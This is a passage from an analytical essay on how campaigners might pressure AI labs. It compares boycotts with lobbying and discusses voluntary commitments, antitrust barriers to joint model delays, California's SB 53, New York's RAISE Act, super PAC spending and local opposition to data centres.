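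AI fits both descriptions. Chatbots resemble petrol in that users can switch supplier in minutes. But only a few companies can train the most capable models, and all of them want to. The model would therefore predict that campaigners will boycott a particular lab over its behaviour, but lobby governments over how fast the whole industry should move.

### When a voluntary promise weakens support for a law

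Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether companies can prevent new laws by restraining themselves a little. In experiments, they presented voters, activists and government officials with companies' voluntary environmental programmes and measured how this affected each group's demand for regulation. The Audubon Society, which works to protect birds, helped them reach the activists.

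Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter laws. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. Malhotra explained in an article for Stanford GSB (2019) that a company signals it is trying to solve the problem so that politicians and the public will think a burdensome law is unnecessary. One of his examples is the circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading on a stock exchange after a sharp fall. Having this rule may make governments less likely to impose a tax.

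Answering a researcher's question is easier than dropping a real campaign, so the effect on professional campaigners may be smaller outside an experiment. Still, it is surprising that activists responded at all, since they are presumably the hardest to satisfy.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 were modest, voluntary and nearly industry-wide, so they come close to the kind of promise that should most weaken support for a law. California still passed its safety law the next year, but that law required little more than the companies had promised.

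### When companies want a law

Self-regulation can also create support for a law. Suppose one lab already spends $20 million a year on safety tests and its rival spends nothing. A law requiring the tests would cost the rival $20 million a year and cost the first lab nothing extra, so the first lab has a reason to support it.

Something similar happened with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 1975, as American shoppers began to avoid aerosol sprays, the company that made Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. DuPont, the world's largest CFC manufacturer, announced its support for international limits in 1986, a year before governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. DuPont was working on substitutes, and it expected tighter American rules that would not apply to its European competitors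 without a treaty.

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025 for a similar reason. It already published a safety framework, but argued that without a law, labs would be tempted to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on the concession. Malhotra and colleagues found that the public is most satisfied when every company makes an inexpensive promise, and such a promise gives none of them a reason to want a law. An expensive promise by one company satisfies the public less and gives that company a reason to want a law that binds its rivals. Campaigners whose main aim is a law might therefore do better to win an expensive concession from one lab than an inexpensive one from all of them.

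### A cheap ask and an expensive one

Johnston's rule shows how much two demands on the same lab can differ. Suppose a lab has annual sales of $40 billion and makes 50 cents of profit on each additional dollar of sales (all figures are invented). Campaigners ask it to publish its safety test results. That takes twenty people who each cost $1 million a year, so *C* is $20 million a year.

Another group asks the lab to delay its next model by three months. The lab expects the model to bring in $2 billion a month, so it would lose $6 billion of sales, $3 billion of which would be profit. If its rivals don't wait, it would also lose customers. Losing 5 percent of its existing sales for two years would cost it another $2 billion of profit.

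| Ask | Cost to the lab (*C*) | Sales a campaign must drive away | Share of yearly sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish safety tests | $20 million | $40 million | 0.1% |
| Delay a model, if rivals also delay | $3 billion | $6 billion | 15% |
| Delay a model alone | $5 billion | $10 billion | 25% |

The cancellations claimed by QuitGPT were worth about $48 million a year. At the same profit rate, losing that revenue would cost this lab $24 million. That would be enough to win the safety tests, but less than half a percent of what it would take to win a delay. Bad press and unhappy staff would increase *W*, but hardly by a factor of two hundred.

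### Does falling behind have a limit?

Johnston worried in 2023 that a lab that delayed alone might face losses with no upper limit. Unlike a restaurant chain switching to cage-free eggs, a lab can't work out the most it could lose. He pointed to Google, which had more than 90 percent of the web search market and still treated the arrival of Microsoft's chatbot as an emergency.

The worry has become more serious since then because labs are using AI to build better AI, so a small lead might grow. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's share filing, the company's central plan is to have its models improve their successors, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if this plan fails.

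But if a delay is so expensive, campaigners can use the threat of one. They only have to create some risk of slowing the lab down, for example by holding up a permit for a data centre, and that risk doesn't have to cost the lab as much as losing the race would. If a local campaign has a 1 percent chance of delaying the model by three months, the expected cost is 1 percent of $5 billion, or $50 million, which is more than twice the cost of publishing the tests. Johnston accepted this argument within a few weeks and became much less certain that campaigns against AI companies couldn't work.

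This works only for demands that the lab can easily meet, though. To make the lab accept a three-month delay, campaigners would have to threaten it with an almost certain delay of at least three months, and a campaign that could do that would have little need for the lab's agreement.

Johnston's second concern was that campaigners' demands weren't precise enough. A company will readily promise to "take safety seriously" because nobody can prove it broke the promise. Animal groups faced this problem when they wanted healthier breeds of chicken but didn't yet know which breeds were best. They got companies to promise to use whichever breeds a named certifier approved after research that was still under way. A lab could make the same kind of promise about safety tests if there were a certifier that both sides trusted.

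### Substitutes for oil, modified crops and AI

Another objection is that campaigns against oil companies benefited from cheaper solar panels and batteries. Investors and banks began to turn away from fossil fuels at about the time clean energy became cheap enough to replace some of them. On this view, the campaigns mostly asked people to do what was already becoming profitable, and AI has no equivalent substitute.

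The essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* partly supports this. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as when the essay appeared, and clean energy is now often the cheaper choice, which attracts companies that don't care about the climate. The essay argues that safe AI will probably never be cheaper than unsafe AI, and concludes that governments will have to make everyone stop doing dangerous things. But it also argues that AI safety measures will cost almost nothing compared with rebuilding the world's energy system.

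The objection is weaker against modest demands, because someone who dislikes how one lab behaves can use another lab's chatbot. Many of the tasks people give to AI also have older alternatives, such as ordinary software or a junior employee. The objection is much stronger against a demand that nobody build more capable models, because a business that wants what those models can do would have no other way to get it.

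Europe's fight over genetically modified (GM) crops is a useful comparison because campaigners there stopped a profitable technology without a disaster to point to. Opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 percent in France between 1996 and 1999, and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. Mad cow disease, though unrelated to genetic modification, had shaken people's trust in food regulators, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, announced in 1997, made biology seem more alarming. Protests were often small, but newspapers covered them eagerly.

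European governments acted against GM crops before supermarkets did. Several countries began to ban approved GM crops in 1997. The British supermarket chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and Europe's other big supermarkets followed over the next year or so. In June 1999 five governments refused to approve any new GM crops, which stopped approvals across the European Union for years. By 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on less than 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

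The supermarket campaigns therefore strengthened an existing political trend, and having Green parties in government in France and Germany helped. The supermarkets also gave up very little, because ordinary soy served shoppers just as well as GM soy. By contrast, hundreds of millions of people would notice if chatbots disappeared. The GM case is encouraging for people who want governments to restrict AI, but much less so for people who hope companies will restrict it themselves.

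### Why labs want a slowdown to bind everyone

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's filing shows that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but won't carry out most of *Pacing the Frontier* alone, because it thinks the rest is useless unless the whole industry takes part.

That position can be sincere. Suppose each of three labs thinks a joint three-month delay is worth $4 billion to it, because the delay makes a terrible accident less likely. In the example above, a joint delay costs each lab $3 billion, so all three would gain. But each would gain more if only the other two delayed, because it would get most of the extra safety and some of their customers. So none of them will delay first without a guarantee that the others will too.

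This position is also convenient, since a lab can support a slowdown in public and do nothing until its competitors agree. Campaigners can test whether a lab means it by asking for steps the lab could take alone, such as letting in evaluators, and by checking whether its lobbyists are asking for the law it says it needs.

The labs can't easily give each other a guarantee because competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law, even if their intentions are good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that the society could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. A court could reject a pact to delay AI models for safety's sake on the same grounds. Brazil's soy traders eventually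 won in court over their pact, but they first spent a year under threat from the competition authority.

Agreements to publish tests or to warn each other about dangerous flaws are probably much safer legally, since they don't limit what anyone sells. American law also generally protects competitors who lobby together, even for a law that would reduce competition. Labs can therefore jointly ask Congress to slow them all down, though they might be sued for agreeing among themselves to slow down. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law.

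### What lobbying has won

Lobbying for AI safety has produced laws in California and New York, and in both states the final version was weaker than the first.

| State | First version | What became law |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1047 (2024) required safety plans, outside audits and a way to shut a model down, and let the state sue over catastrophic harm | SB 53 (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers |
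| New York | The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation | The amended act resembles California's law, with incident reports due within 72 hours and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He signed SB 53 exactly a year later. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and the law is due to take effect in January 2027.

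Both laws require roughly what campaigners have asked of individual labs, which is to publish safety information and keep promises. Neither makes a lab delay a model. A law has the advantage of covering every large developer, and a lab can't withdraw from it as the soy traders withdrew from their moratorium. But both laws mostly enforce promises that the companies chose themselves.

Companies usually lobby more successfully than citizens' groups in the United States. In one comparison of lobbying campaigns, companies there succeeded 89 percent of the time and citizens' groups 40 percent. In Europe, both succeeded about 60 percent of the time.

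Opponents of state AI laws have also tried to override them from Washington. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. An attempt to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill failed that December, and President Trump then directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 was still in force in September 2026.

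A patchwork of local rules helped the opponents of GM crops. Biotech companies wanted one set of rules for all of Europe, but sceptical countries could block rules they thought too weak. AI companies have also complained about a patchwork and asked for a national standard, but Congress could pass a weak standard that overrides California's and New York's laws without either state's consent.

### Election money and local refusals

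Politicians who support AI laws can become targets too. Leading the Future, the super PAC that some OpenAI staff objected to, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding. That November it named its first target, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In terms of Johnston's rule, the PAC raises what politicians expect to lose by voting for regulation, so it can make other legislators hesitate without defeating every candidate it targets.

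In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. That was more than a quarter of what the opposing group, Leading the Future, had raised by the end of June. The best-funded supporters of AI regulation therefore depend partly on a lab they want to regulate.

Money has had less influence in local fights over data centres. Councillors answer to local residents, and a super PAC can do little to change residents' minds. The research project Data Center Watch found that local opponents blocked $18 billion worth of American projects and delayed another $46 billion worth between May 2024 and March 2025. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a huge complex known as Project Blue.

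These refusals are the closest campaigners have come to physically slowing AI, but developers can get around them. Project Blue's developer kept pursuing the site outside Tucson's city limits. Refusals will affect a lab only if so many places refuse that it can't find land and power elsewhere in time.

### Choosing a route, or using both

Speed is the best argument for pressing companies directly. OpenAI changed its Pentagon contract within three days, while California took more than a year and a half to get from the introduction of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53. Campaigners can also press a company when the legislature is deadlocked or hostile. They may not need a law if they are making a small request, such as asking a company to publish a test or name an outside evaluator.

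Governments are a better target than companies for any demand that would put a lab behind its rivals. A law can make all the labs in a country delay at once, so none of them faces a loss of unknown size from falling behind the others. It also avoids the antitrust problem that labs could face if they agreed among themselves to delay. Labs abroad could still continue unless a treaty bound them too. Lobbying for such a law is slow and may fail, but a boycott seems unlikely to make every lab delay.

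Pressure on companies and lobbying can also strengthen each other. In the waiting game, the cost of a boycott and the threat of a law add up, so a campaign too weak to win alone may succeed while a bill is pending. OpenAI kept its nonprofit in control when campaigners were complaining and two attorneys general could block its plans. Animal groups divide the work similarly, with some negotiating politely with food companies while others threaten them with protests.

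Campaigners can also target a company's lobbying. BP could leave a pro-drilling group without closing any wells, and OpenAI could drop its support for a liability shield in Illinois without changing its models. Such demands are easy to meet at the time, but meeting them may help pass a law that burdens the company later, and a lab may foresee this and resist.

If campaigners pressure companies while also lobbying governments, a company may make a voluntary concession before a law passes, making the law seem less urgent. Campaigners can reduce this risk by asking companies for both a concession and support for legislation. For example, a lab that agrees to publish its safety tests could also agree to support a bill requiring its competitors to do the same. Once it had made that commitment, the lab would have a commercial reason to want the bill passed.
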